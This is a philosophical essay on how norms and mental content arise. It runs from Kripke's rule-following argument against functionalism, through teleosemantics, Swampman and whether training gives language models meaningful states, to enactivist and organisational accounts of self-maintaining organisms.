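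The natural reply is that the calculator would show 125 if somebody pressed the keys, even if nobody ever does, but this doesn't settle which of its outputs would be mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* lists this approach, which explains meaning by dispositions, as one of the two most discussed direct answers to Kripke. The dispositions of a real calculator don't match plus. An eight-digit model cannot give the sum of 99,999,999 and 1, and any model may show nonsense when its battery runs low. If everything it would do counts, it computes an irregular function that includes the error signs and the nonsense, and it never makes a mistake in computing it. Similarly, a person who regularly forgets to carry is disposed to give wrong sums, yet she is trying to add. To treat her or the calculator as adding, we have to decide which dispositions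 are errors, and that was the original question.

Kripke applied this to functionalism in a long footnote and in 1984 lectures that remained largely unpublished. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, works from a transcript of one of the lectures. Functionalists hold that multiplying in one's head is running a certain kind of program, so they need to say what makes a program one for multiplying. They can't answer that the machine running it gives the product of any two numbers. A machine with a fixed memory can add numbers of any length, because it has to remember only what it carries from one column to the next, but it cannot multiply numbers of any length. A Turing machine with unlimited storage could, but it is an abstract program, and every physical device that runs it will sometimes malfunction and eventually break. Burgess imagines a rival function, "nultiplication", which gives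 the product for numbers below some enormous N and zero otherwise. He suggests a power of ten somewhat above the number of particles in the visible universe, but this is too small, since computers multiply numbers of several hundred digits in ordinary encryption. If N had more digits than there are particles, no one would ever give an answer that distinguished the two functions.

Kripke objects to the proposal that a machine multiplies if it would give the product whenever it did not malfunction, and Burgess regards this objection as the crucial step. A thing malfunctions only if it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and being supposed to do something is not a physical property like mass. Physics can determine whether a device departs from program T and whether it departs from program T′, but not which of the two it ought to follow. We can ask a calculator's engineers which program it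 ought to follow, but nobody engineered the brain, so it is like a machine that, in Kripke's phrase, just fell from the sky.

Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, argues that the difficulty is circular. To tell which function a machine computes, we have to idealise its behaviour by leaving out the breakdowns, but we can't identify the breakdowns without already knowing the function. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, extends the argument to ordinary computers. In his simplified model, each step of a run can end in two ways, and the outcome that is normal for one function is a breakdown for another. A run of ten steps can therefore take 1,024 different routes.

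A mechanist such as Piccinini would look inside the calculator. An adding circuit treats every column in the same way, whereas a device for quus would need a part that compares the inputs with 57, and the calculator has no such part. This is a good answer to the original example, and it shows that Kripke's sceptic shouldn't consider only outputs. But it doesn't explain malfunction. Suppose that a worn gear tooth in a mechanical adder slips and loses a ten. The worn tooth is as much a part of the mechanism as the other teeth. A full causal description of the adder would let us predict that it will show 115 for 68 + 57, but wouldn't include the fact that 115 is wrong.

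Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argued that the standard account of computing a function can escape the circle. One way to attempt this is to list the conditions of normal operation in purely physical terms, such as a range of voltages and unbroken wiring, and ask what the machine would do if they held for as long as the calculation took. The list need not mention the function. But a list that counted worn gear teeth as normal would be equally precise, and physics gives no reason to prefer either list.

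David Lewis and his followers looked for the standard of correctness in nature. On their view, some distinctions exist in the world itself, and plus follows one of them while quus does not. The machine's imperfect answers would then count as attempts at plus because plus is the most natural function close to them. Burgess finds this unbelievable but offers no argument against it, and he would like to know whether Kripke has a better reply. Even if Lewis was right, being close to a natural function isn't enough to make a departure from it a mistake. A thrown ball's path is close to a parabola, which is among the most natural curves, but the ball doesn't make a mistake when air resistance causes it to fall short.

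Burgess also doubts that the argument applies to every kind of functionalism. Lewis defined mental states by rough generalisations that don't mention ideal machines, such as that injuries typically cause pain and pain typically causes a wish to be rid of it. This seems right, but generalisations about what typically happens will include people's typical errors, so they can't by themselves show which of two beliefs is mistaken.

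*A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) relies on the argument to conclude that nothing can follow a rule of logic or mathematics in virtue of its physical properties alone. If "physical properties" means the properties a thing has now, a naturalist can accept this conclusion and use the thing's past to explain how it follows a rule.

### A frog and a pellet

When a fly crosses a frog's field of view, cells in the frog's eye fire and its tongue strikes. The tongue also strikes when an experimenter flicks a small dark pellet past, and it seems natural to say that the frog has then made a mistake. A theory of content should explain why this is a mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, add that it must do so using only relations between things that don't yet have meaning, since otherwise the explanation would be circular.

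Conceptual role theories would suit a computational functionalist best, because they identify the content of a state with its place in a network of inferences and other transitions, which a program could determine. This works well for the word "and", since understanding it is roughly being ready to infer "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", and to infer each of these from "it is cold and wet". But a word like "fly" also has to connect to something in the world, and the theories explain this badly. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks are internally coherent, and coherence doesn't determine which of them fits our world. In the frog, activity in the eye leads to a strike of the tongue, and nothing in that sequence has any special connection with flies. If we extend the role to include outside causes, pellets are among them, so firing at pellets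 is part of the state's actual role. To exclude pellets, we would need to know which role the state is supposed to have, which was Kripke's question about the calculator.

Fred Dretske began with information instead. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), a signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so is 1, given the signal and what the receiver already knows. Suppose flies cause 90% of the firings of the frog's detector and pellets cause the rest. The probability of a fly given a firing is then only 0.9, so the firing does not carry the information that a fly is there. It does carry the information that a fly or a pellet is there, but this is true every time, so a state that means whatever reliably causes it can never be wrong.

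Lowering the required probability to 0.9 would not help much, because "fly or pellet" would still fit the firings better than "fly" does. Dretske therefore suggested that a signal gets its meaning during a period of learning, when a teacher ensures that only the right things set it off. His critics pointed out that a pellet would also have set it off during that period if anyone had shown one. Frogs also don't learn from a teacher to strike at flies. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention a further requirement, that the system must use the information. This rules out smoke, which carries information about fire but doesn't use it, but it still allows the frog's signal to mean "fly or pellet", because the frog's tongue responds to the signal in the same way whichever one caused it.

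Selected-effects theories also appeal to history, defining a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier copies of it. Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, trace the account to Larry Wright, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so pumping is the function. A heart that has never pumped properly is still defective. Frogs likewise survived because their detectors fired when there was something to eat, so a detector that fires at a pellet has failed to perform its function, however often this happens. Teleosemantics applies this idea to content, and it makes error possible because what a state is supposed to do does not depend on what it does now.

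Burgess thinks that Darwin removed purposes from biology, so a Darwinian can say what the heart does but not what it is "there for". Millikan and Neander agree that nobody intended the heart to do anything, but they claim that "for" can report a historical fact, and that this fact separates working hearts from broken ones without anyone's interpretation. If they are right, the brain's evolutionary history makes its malfunctions real in the same way. Coelho Mollo and Millière borrow Neander's phrase "descriptive normativity" for this modest kind of standard.

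### Fly, food or small dark thing

It is harder to say exactly what the frog got wrong. In the ponds where frogs evolved, most small dark moving things were flies, and flies were food, so a frog that struck at a small dark thing was usually striking at a fly and at food too. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection therefore cannot determine whether the frog's state means *fly*, *food* or *small dark thing*. If it means *small dark thing*, the frog made no mistake, because the pellet was small and dark.

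Selection is more discriminating than this suggests. Elliott Sober described a toy in which balls fall through layers of ever smaller holes, so that only the smallest reach the bottom. Those balls all happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, since a small red ball would get through and a large green one would not. Similarly, it made no difference to frogs whether they ate a fly or some other nourishing insect. This removes *fly* from the list but leaves the other two, because an insect's food value explains why the frog survived, and its size and darkness explain why the detector fired.

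Millikan and Neander disagree about what the frog's signal means. Millikan looks at what the signal is used for. The tongue and stomach do their job only if the frog catches food, so the signal means food and is mistaken when a pellet triggers it. Neander looks instead at what the detector was built to respond to. Biologists explain hunting in toads, whose vision is closely related to that of frogs, by simple visual features, and a toad will strike at a strip of cardboard that moves lengthwise like a worm. On her account, the frog's visual system correctly represents the pellet as a small dark moving thing, and the failure occurs only later, when the stomach receives something that isn't food.

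Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) bases the content of a system's inner states on the system's task. A system has a task if it robustly produces some outcome in varied circumstances, and if producing it in the past helped to keep the behaviour going, through natural selection, learning from feedback or the survival of the individual. The content of an inner state is whatever it must correspond to for us to explain how the system succeeds at the task. The frog's task is feeding, and the correlation between its inner state and edible things explains how it feeds, so the state is again mistaken when a pellet triggers it. An advantage of Shea's account is that a creature can acquire content in its own lifetime. But the account also makes content depend on which explanation is best, and critics may ask whether that is a fact about nature or depends on the person explaining.

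A theory can leave some vagueness about whether a frog's state represents flies or food, because the frog doesn't have separate thoughts about the two. People do have such separate thoughts, and they also add. Selection does not obviously favour plus over quus, because our ancestors met only a finite number of cases. Millikan answers with the example of the male hoverfly, which intercepts a passing female by turning through an angle that depends on how fast her image moves across his eye. No ancestor met every possible speed, so the record also fits a rule with an exception at some speed that never occurred. Millikan replies that the simple rule fully explains why the ancestors succeeded, and the exception adds nothing to that explanation. This is more than Lewis could offer, since following the simple rule actually brought the flies together. But it still depends on there being a fact about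 which explanation is right.

Coelho Mollo and Millière say that philosophers of cognitive science largely agree that the main ingredients of content are information and a history of selection or learning. Freestone says in *Semantics in robotics* that no account of aboutness has won acceptance, and proposes that science discard the notion and treat it as a by-product of how people think. These claims are compatible, because philosophers can agree on the ingredients without accepting a theory. Freestone's proposal is severe, though, because without aboutness neither the frog nor a biologist's theory of frogs could be mistaken about anything.

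### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys his body as he stands nearby. By coincidence, the tree's molecules form an exact copy of him. This copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to go on writing his articles. Davidson concluded that Swampman could not mean anything by his words, because he had never learned them. Selected-effects theories also imply that Swampman's heart has no function, because he has no ancestors, so it would not be malfunctioning if it stopped.

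A computational functionalist has to say that Swampman has the same beliefs Davidson had, because Swampman's brain performs the same computation in the same material. So if selected-effects theories are true, Swampman is a counterexample to computational functionalism about beliefs.

Millikan and Neander answer that they are describing what content is in the actual world, as a chemist describes water, not analysing what people would say about impossible coincidences. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different composition would not be water, even if people felt strongly that it was. This reply is legitimate, but it leaves an awkward case. If Swampman adds 68 and 57 on paper, writes 115, checks his working, crosses it out and writes 125, he seems to have corrected an error. On Shea's account, he could soon correct real errors, because feedback and survival would begin to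 give him tasks within his first days. Organisational accounts ignore the past and define a part's function as its present contribution to a system that maintains itself, so Swampman's heart would have a function from its first beat.

### Can training do the work of selection?

A neural network has no ancestors, but it has a history of training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its connections to reduce its errors. Training differs from natural selection because no population of competing networks reproduces and dies. But it resembles learning, which Shea and others accept as a source of functions.

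Coelho Mollo and Millière use the name "vector grounding problem" for the question of whether this gives a language model's states any content. It is Harnad's problem applied to systems that work with vectors, or long lists of numbers, instead of symbols. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated it in 2020 with a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways. The octopus learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and begins to answer them itself, though it has never seen a coconut or a tree.

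Coelho Mollo and Millière first argue that neither sensory data nor shared structure is enough to make a model's states about the world. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the recordings. The network would have rich links between words and images, but all of these would be links among its own representations. GPT-3's states do mirror the relations among colours. After seeing a few colour words paired with the numbers that computers use for colours, it could supply roughly the right numbers for other colour words. But structural mappings are as easy to find as those between Putnam's rock and a program, so a mapping alone cannot make the states be about colour.

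Their own solution uses the two standard ingredients. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they heard of it from others, in a chain that leads back to people who handled it. Text puts a model at the end of such chains. The second ingredient, a history, comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers by standards that usually include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training adjusts the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will rank highly. Suppose a model has answered both "Canberra" and "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, and people preferred the first. Training then strengthens the inner states that lead to "Canberra", and it does so because Canberra is the capital. If the model later answers "Sydney", it fails to do something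 that its training gave it the function of doing.

In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière thought that next-word prediction was too closely tied to text to supply a standard by which a model's states could be mistaken. In a 2026 post about the final version of their paper, they tentatively suggest that it sometimes can. For example, a network that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may come to encode the position on the board, and researchers who alter this encoding can change its predictions. Coelho Mollo and Millière also warn that a model's states may have contents that match no human concept, because its history is so unlike ours.

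Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, a reply published in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023, objects that the model gets its connection with the world from the raters. A frog that snaps at pellets goes hungry, but nothing comparable happens to a model, whose training selects for answers that people find adequate. The objection brings back the problem of the frog's two candidates. If the raters wrongly believed that Sydney was the capital, training would strengthen "Sydney". So the states may have the function of tracking what is true or of tracking what raters approve, and since the two mostly coincide, the training history does not clearly favour truth.

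But borrowing is not always a defect. A child learns that 7 × 8 is 56 because a teacher marks 54 wrong, and we don't conclude that her belief is about the teacher. Coelho Mollo and Millière can also say that dependence on people explains how the states got their content, not whether they have it. Cojocariu would answer that the child, unlike the model, already deals with things before she has words for them, as a cat deals with a mouse. He calls this grounding a "phenomenological achievement of organisms" and says theories like teleosemantics overlook it because they can describe only what is publicly expressible. This last charge is weak, because a theory can be about something other than words even though it is stated in words, as a theory of digestion is. The claim about organisms is more serious, but it needs an argument that content requires experience. The cat example doesn't provide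 one, since the cat also has a history of selection and learning, which could explain its content instead.

The raters also matter less in some newer systems. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robots trained on a combination of images, language, body position and the results of movement. In such a robot, an inner state may persist because it helped a gripper close on a cup. People still chose the task, but their opinion doesn't determine whether the gripper holds the cup.

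In a reply beneath the 2026 post, Wolfgang Stegemann wrote that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more complicated causes change nothing in principle. This doesn't count against the paper, which claims only that models can have states with content, and explicitly not that they understand anything. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, raised a better question. Engineers also tune the controllers that keep machines at a steady speed or temperature, and keep the settings that work, so he asked how models differ from these controllers. The difference may not be large. If a history of tuning for success is enough for content, content is fairly easy to have, and a controller may have a little of it.

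### Being right and being well off

Suppose a random-number generator happened to produce a network identical to a trained language model. The two would perform the same computation and print the same text, but on a historical theory only the trained one would have states about Canberra. So on any theory that explains the frog's error by its past, present computation does not determine what a state is about. Functionalists can still claim that the material does not matter, since silicon can have a history of training just as nerve cells have a history of selection. They can also widen their notion of function to include this history, but then they can't say that running the right program is enough for having beliefs.

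The life-based critics want more than a standard of correctness. Kripke is often read as holding that what a speaker means determines what she ought to do, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he said in a 2021 seminar that he had only conditional requirements in mind. For example, if you want to give the sum of 68 and 57, you ought to say 125. A calculator that shows 115 fails to meet the same standard, but it doesn't want to give the sum, and nothing about the standard makes it want to.

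Animals can also be better off with a tendency to make mistakes. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that prey animals may often take harmless things for predators, because a needless escape does little harm and missing a predator can be fatal. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle is wrong most of the time but better off for it. A trait can also do what selection favoured and still harm its owner. Desmond and Huneman describe the view, associated with Richard Dawkins, that an organism's behaviour ultimately benefits its genes. For example, a Pacific salmon dies from the exhaustion of spawning, but its ancestors reproduced successfully by spawning in the same way.

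Unlike the calculator and the language model, the frog starves if it fills its stomach with pellets, a difference that plays no part in any of these theories. It would starve even if it had formed by accident in a swamp the week before, with no ancestors and therefore, on the selected-effects account, nothing to be mistaken about.

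## How is a self-maintaining system supposed to create norms?

A frog needs food because its body keeps breaking down and has to rebuild itself. Jonas, Varela and their successors try to derive norms from this need alone. In their view, things are good or bad for any system that has to keep acting to exist, whatever its history and whether or not anyone observes it. The simplest case is a single cell, which has this need but no nervous system or thoughts.

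### A bacterium in a pond

A cup of tea left on a table cools to room temperature and stays there, a state physicists call equilibrium. A living bacterium stays far from equilibrium. For instance, it keeps salts at different concentrations from the water around it. This takes energy, so the bacterium has to keep taking in sugar and releasing heat and waste.

A running fridge is also away from equilibrium, but a factory made its parts and a mechanic replaces them, while the bacterium makes its own. Its enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, break down sugar for energy and building material. Other molecules in the cell assemble this material into new proteins, including more enzymes. Enzymes also make the fatty molecules of the membrane around the cell, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work. If the membrane burst, the enzymes would drift into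 the pond and the cell could no longer make its parts, including new membrane.

None of these parts lasts. Proteins lose their shape and membranes leak, so a bacterium that could no longer renew itself would eventually fall apart. Enactivists call this condition precariousness. A pebble in the same pond is not precarious in this sense, because it will still be there next year without doing anything.

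The bacterium can renew itself only within certain limits, called its viability conditions. It needs enough sugar, for example, and water that is not too hot. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013) illustrates this with an imaginary cell whose reactions speed up with heat until, above 57 °C, it can no longer get rid of waste fast enough and bursts. If its chemistry were different, the limit would be different too. So no temperature of the pond is good or bad in itself, but some temperatures are bad for this cell because of how it works.

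On this argument, more sugar is better for the bacterium and scalding water is worse, even though nobody chose the standard. Varela made the point in the 1990s by noting that sucrose is only a molecule until there is a cell that can live on it, which makes it food. Many critics accept these facts but deny that "better" and "worse" here express a norm rather than one more fact about what keeps bacteria going.

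### Kant's natural purposes

The idea that an organism is its own purpose goes back at least to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Gambarotto and Mossio (2022), in *Enactivism and the Hegelian Stance on Intrinsic Purposiveness*, follow a reading on which Kant took mechanical explanation to run only from the parts to the whole. In an organism, the whole seems to determine the parts as well. This is also true of a watch in a way, since the watchmaker had the whole in mind before cutting the wheels. But one wheel of a watch moves another without producing it, and a broken watch doesn't repair itself, whereas a tree grows the leaves that feed it.

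Kant called such things natural purposes. He thought that people cannot make sense of organisms without the idea of purpose, but he didn't conclude that purposes really exist in nature. He also thought that science allows only mechanical explanations, and that we cannot know what ultimately lies behind the appearance of purpose. According to Weber and Varela's *Life after Kant* (2002), he had no hope of a Newton who would explain a blade of grass mechanically.

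Charles Darwin is often thought to have been that Newton. Natural selection explains why a bird's wings suit flight even though nobody designed them. Weber and Varela reply that this explains apparent design but not what they call intrinsic teleology, a living thing's directedness towards its own continuation. Gambarotto and Mossio agree, and add that selection could not begin until there were purposive organisms struggling to exist. That seems too strong, because strands of RNA evolve in a test tube if chemists supply the enzyme that copies them, and the strands do nothing to maintain themselves. But selection among bacteria depends on some of them failing to stay alive, so a theory of selection takes for granted the self-maintenance that Kant found puzzling.

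### Jonas on metabolism, and autopoiesis

From the early 1950s, Hans Jonas described how metabolism sets living things apart. A pebble keeps the same matter and persists as long as nothing destroys it, whereas a bacterium constantly replaces its matter, and only its form persists. The bacterium is therefore free of any particular piece of matter but always needs more, which Jonas called a needful freedom. He held that a living thing's existence is also its task, since it continues only if it does something. In a 1968 essay that Barandiaran and Egbert quote, he wrote of the organism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal."

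Jonas went further and held that organisms are concerned about their own existence, and that we can recognise this concern because we are living bodies ourselves. Because a bacterium depends on its own activity, it may have something at stake. The claim that it also has an inner point of view doesn't follow from this and needs much more support. Jonas also gave special importance to the possibility of irrevocable death, but a cell can have needs whether or not its death would be final.

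In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela arrived at a similar picture independently of Jonas. They defined living things by autopoiesis, or self-making. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components that keep the network running and form the boundary between it and its surroundings. In 1974, they and Ricardo Uribe illustrated the idea with a computer model. On a grid, a catalyst joins particles into links, which form a chain that closes around the catalyst. Links decay at random, but the chain lets fresh particles in and keeps loose links from escaping, so a loose link can replace one that decays in the chain.

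Maturana and Varela used this definition to keep purposes out of biology. They said that living systems have none, and that talk of purpose belongs to an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind. *Life after Kant*, written with the philosopher Andreas Weber and published after Varela's death, combines autopoiesis with Jonas and concludes that organisms are subjects with purposes and values of their own. It argues that a cell, by producing itself, makes itself a distinct individual, and that its purpose is to continue as that individual. This gives the cell a point of view from which things in its surroundings are good, bad or indifferent. Enactivists call acting from such a point of view sense-making.

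The convergence between the theory of autopoiesis and Jonas's philosophy is less impressive than Weber and Varela suggest when they present the two as independent lines of thought that strengthened each other. The biology of autopoiesis was much the same in 2002 as in 1974, when Varela thought it showed that living systems have no purpose. By 2002 he was reading it as Jonas would have, so the idea of purpose came from Jonas, while the theory of autopoiesis contributed the idea of circular production. It would take a further argument to show that circular production brings purpose with it.

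### Alive, dead and getting worse

The theory of autopoiesis also has a gap that an enactivist can see. A system either has autopoietic organisation or lacks it. The cell that bursts above 57 °C is still producing itself at 56 °C, just as it was at 30 °C, so if all that counts is whether self-production continues, the two temperatures are equally good for it. A bacterium could then be alive or dead, but it could not be ailing or recovering.

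Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, tried to fill this gap with a second capacity, which he called adaptivity. An adaptive system can, at least in some circumstances, detect whether its state is moving towards or away from the limit of viability. If the state is moving towards the limit, the system acts to slow or reverse the drift before it reaches the limit. Suppose two cells are both at 50 °C, one warming and the other cooling. If the cells are adaptive, they will respond differently even though their temperature is the same. The warming cell might swim away, for example, while the cooling cell stays put.

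Toughness alone doesn't make a system adaptive. A cell whose only protection was a thick wall might survive up to 65 °C, but it would do the same thing at 64 °C as at 30 °C, and then burst. Autopoiesis doesn't guarantee adaptivity either, so on Di Paolo's account a system could in principle produce itself without making sense of its situation.

One might object that the cell was already worse off at 56 °C than at 30 °C because it was closer to the limit, whether or not it could do anything about it. This seems right about what is good for the cell, but Di Paolo was concerned with what the difference is for the cell itself. If a distance from a limit makes no difference to anything the cell does, it is hard to distinguish from one that only an observer has measured. So adaptivity may be better understood as what lets a system register a difference between better and worse than as what creates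 that difference. Whether registering it amounts to being guided by a norm is a further question.

Enactivists have since developed the theory further, and Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) warn that the common label "autopoietic enactivism" can mislead, because the later ideas extend the original theory and perhaps depart from it. Barrett still doubts that a purely proscriptive norm is sufficient. Such a norm only forbids an organism to cross its limits of viability, which leaves almost all of its behaviour undetermined.

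### Flames, bacteria and hearts

The psychologist Mark Bickhard reached similar conclusions with an argument that relies less on life itself. His theory, interactivism, starts with the example of a candle flame. The flame's heat melts and vaporises the wax that fuels it, and the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen. Bickhard calls the flame self-maintenant because it helps create the conditions it needs. However, the flame can do nothing about it when the wax is almost gone.

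A bacterium can switch between different ways of maintaining itself as conditions change. While sugar is becoming more concentrated, it keeps swimming in the same direction, and when the concentration falls, it tends to tumble and set off in a new one. Bickhard calls such a system recursively self-maintenant, meaning that it maintains its own ability to maintain itself. In his view, something serves a function for a system if it helps keep that system away from equilibrium, so even a flame's heat has a function for the flame. He developed this account of function with Wayne Christensen in a 2002 paper.

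Bickhard also finds the beginnings of representation here. When the bacterium keeps swimming, its activity presupposes that doing so will bring it something it can live on. If the chemical ahead fits its sugar receptors but is indigestible, the presupposition is false, and the cell may starve. A more complex animal can detect such mistakes itself, because it anticipates how an interaction will go and can tell when it goes differently. Bickhard wants content to come from these anticipations of what the system can do, not from a correspondence between an inner state and an outer thing. This lets him account for error without appealing to the creature's ancestors. It is much less clear what the bacterium was wrong about, since "this is sugar", "this is food" and "carry on" would all fit its swimming.

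Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno gave the organisational account of function its standard form in 2009, with the heart as their main example. On their account, a part has a function if it helps maintain the organisation of a system, that organisation in turn produces and maintains the part, and the system contains different parts that make different contributions. The heart meets all three conditions because it pumps blood that carries oxygen and food to every tissue, including its own muscle, and other organs contribute in other ways. Its thumping noise has no function because the noise does not help maintain the body. A doctor may hear a faulty valve in it and save the patient's life, but the doctor is then doing the maintaining, and the patient's heart does not produce the doctor.

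A candle flame fails the third condition because it has no distinct parts doing different jobs. The water cycle also seems circular, since rain fills rivers, rivers fill seas, and seas give off the vapour that falls as rain. To exclude it, Gambarotto and Mossio use the idea of a constraint, a structure that directs a flow of matter or energy. Enzymes and the membrane, for example, constrain the chemistry of a cell. In an organism, such constraints depend on one another for their existence, which Gambarotto and Mossio call organisational closure. The water cycle instead depends mainly on sunlight, gravity and the shape of the land. A river does cut the bed that guides it, but the cycle would continue without that bed.

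Gambarotto and Mossio also use closure to separate the purposes of organisms from those of tools. A kettle exists because it boils water, so there is a loop between what it does and its existence, too. But that loop runs through the people who want tea and the factory that makes kettles to sell to them, while an organism's loop closes within the organism. They add that this is not mysterious, since no effect comes before its cause. The heart's beating today helps maintain the muscle that will beat tomorrow, which is ordinary causation.

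The organisational account has more difficulty with broken parts. When a heart goes into fibrillation, it quivers and pumps almost nothing. If its function is its present contribution, it now seems to have no function, and so can't be failing to perform one. Defenders can reply that the standard comes from the rest of the body, which still needs something to pump its blood to survive. This works for a heart that has just stopped. During an operation, though, a machine may pump the blood while surgeons keep the heart still, and the body doesn't need the heart to beat then. We would still say that its function is to pump. To explain this, the account has to consider what the body needs over a longer period, at least weeks or months. Selected-effects theories don't have this problem, because the heart's ancestry is the same throughout the operation.

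Reproduction is another difficulty. Spawning does nothing to maintain a salmon, but the salmon's spawning organs surely have a function. The usual response is that parents and offspring together form a larger system that maintains itself through time. This accounts for the function, but it makes spawning good for the larger system rather than for the fish. The life-based critics of computation need norms that belong to an individual, and here explaining an organ's function does not explain what is good for the individual.

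### How much food would save it

This account is still rather loose, but modellers had already made part of it precise by following the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who represented an animal's state by a few essential variables, such as its temperature and water level. The animal dies if the combination of values leaves a viable region. Barandiaran and Egbert objected that the modeller usually drew the region's boundary by hand, and that crossing it meant death, so a system could never be in trouble and then recover.

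They therefore built a model that generates its own boundary. A single quantity, *A*, stands for all the chemicals that take part in the cell's self-production, and *F* stands for the food in its surroundings. Two units of *A* and one of *F* react to form three of *A*, and the reaction can also run backwards. Meanwhile *A* decays. With the values they chose, the rate at which *A* changes is

*dA/dt* = 0.5*FA*² − 0.075*A*³ − *A*

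The first term is growth, the second is the reverse reaction and the third is decay. When *F* is held at 1.4, *A* can stay constant at 0, about 1.76 or about 7.57. If *A* starts above 1.76, it moves towards 7.57 and remains there. If it starts below 1.76, decay outpaces growth and *A* falls towards 0. When *F* is below about 1.1, *A* falls towards 0 wherever it starts. The reaction rates thus set a boundary between persisting and dying without anyone having to define it.

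A cell below the boundary is still alive. Barandiaran and Egbert call the region just below the boundary "precarious", in a narrower sense than the one used so far. A cell there will die if its surroundings stay as they are but can recover if they improve. Further down is a terminal region, where no improvement in its surroundings can save the cell. The normative field assigns to each state in the precarious region the smallest increase in food that would make the cell viable again in time.

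A simpler case, made up for this report, shows how this works. Suppose that *dA/dt* = *FA*² − *A*, so that *A* grows only if *FA* is greater than 1. With *F* = 1, a system at *A* = 0.8 is declining and will recover only if *F* rises by more than 0.25, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. A system at *A* = 0.5 needs a rise of more than 1. The table shows how a system that starts at *A* = 0.8 changes if *F* stays at 1.

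| Time | *A* | Rise in *F* needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | more than 0.25 |
| 1.4 | 0.5 | more than 1 |
| 2.8 | 0.2 | more than 4 |

The rise it needs quadruples every 1.4 units of time, so the number reflects urgency as well as need. It also depends on both the system and its surroundings. A system at *A* = 0.5 with *F* = 1.9 needs a rise of just over 0.1, so by this measure it is better off than the one at *A* = 0.8 with *F* = 1, even though there is less of it.

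The model shows that a system's dynamics can produce a graded standard without a designer or a history of selection. The standard applies even to a cell that can neither move nor sense anything, so here, unlike in Di Paolo's account, the difference between bad and worse doesn't depend on adaptivity. Barandiaran and Egbert distinguish norm-establishing, which the model covers so far, from norm-following, which they model by giving the cell a way to swim.

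But some of what makes this a model of life comes from outside the equation. The modeller has to interpret *A* as a living thing, since a similar equation might describe a fad that spreads only while enough people already follow it. *A* also approaches 0 without reaching it, so the modeller has to decide how low it must fall before the cell counts as dead. The terminal region depends on a limit on how fast *F* can rise, because otherwise enough food would rescue any cell with some *A* left. Barandiaran and Egbert suggest that the permeability of the membrane sets this limit, but the model has no membrane. They also say that one self-sustaining reaction is not enough to make an individual, which was the starting point of Weber and Varela's argument.

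The field is also zero everywhere in the viable region, so it doesn't distinguish a cell that is barely surviving from one that is thriving. "Smallest" has a clear meaning only because food is the only thing that varies. If either two more grams of sugar or water three degrees cooler could save a cell, we couldn't say which change was smaller without deciding how to compare degrees with grams. Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge that the field may be difficult to find when several conditions matter at once, and leave the problem open.

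### The information a system lives on

The normative field measures how badly a system is doing. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) instead propose that the meaningful part of a system's information about its surroundings is the part it needs to continue existing. They start from ordinary information theory, which measures how much one can learn about one thing from the state of another and deliberately leaves out meaning.

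To find it, they imagine breaking the connection between a system and its surroundings. Some birds store food in a forest and remember where. Suppose we moved each bird to a random part of another forest. Its brain would be unchanged, but its memories would no longer match where the food is, and over a year many more of the birds would die. If we swapped rocks between fields, they would crumble no faster. Even hurricanes, which draw energy from warm seas much as cells draw it from sugar, would fare about as well after an hour if we moved them to another stretch of warm sea. So the birds' correlation with their surroundings does a lot to keep them alive, while rocks and hurricanes get hardly any such benefit from theirs.

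To measure this, Kolchinsky and Wolpert need a number for how well a system is maintaining itself. They use negative entropy. Entropy here is a measure of how widely a system's possible states are spread, and it is high when the system could be in any of a huge number of states. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange the atoms of a bacterium make a living bacterium, so if the entropy is high, the system is almost certainly dead. The value of the information to the system is then

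Δ*V* = *S*(scrambled) − *S*(actual)

where *S* is the entropy of the system after some chosen time, first with the correlations scrambled at the start and then with them left intact. A positive value means that the information helps. It can also be negative, as it would be for a mutant bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it.

This formula gives the value of all the information together. To separate the useful part, they scramble the correlations partially, by treating some states of the surroundings as if they were the same. Let *X* be the state of the system at the start, *Y* the state of its surroundings, and *φ* a rule for lumping states of the surroundings together. *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits that one thing carries about another. Then

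semantic information = the smallest *I*(*X*; *φ*(*Y*)) that leaves the system's later entropy unchanged

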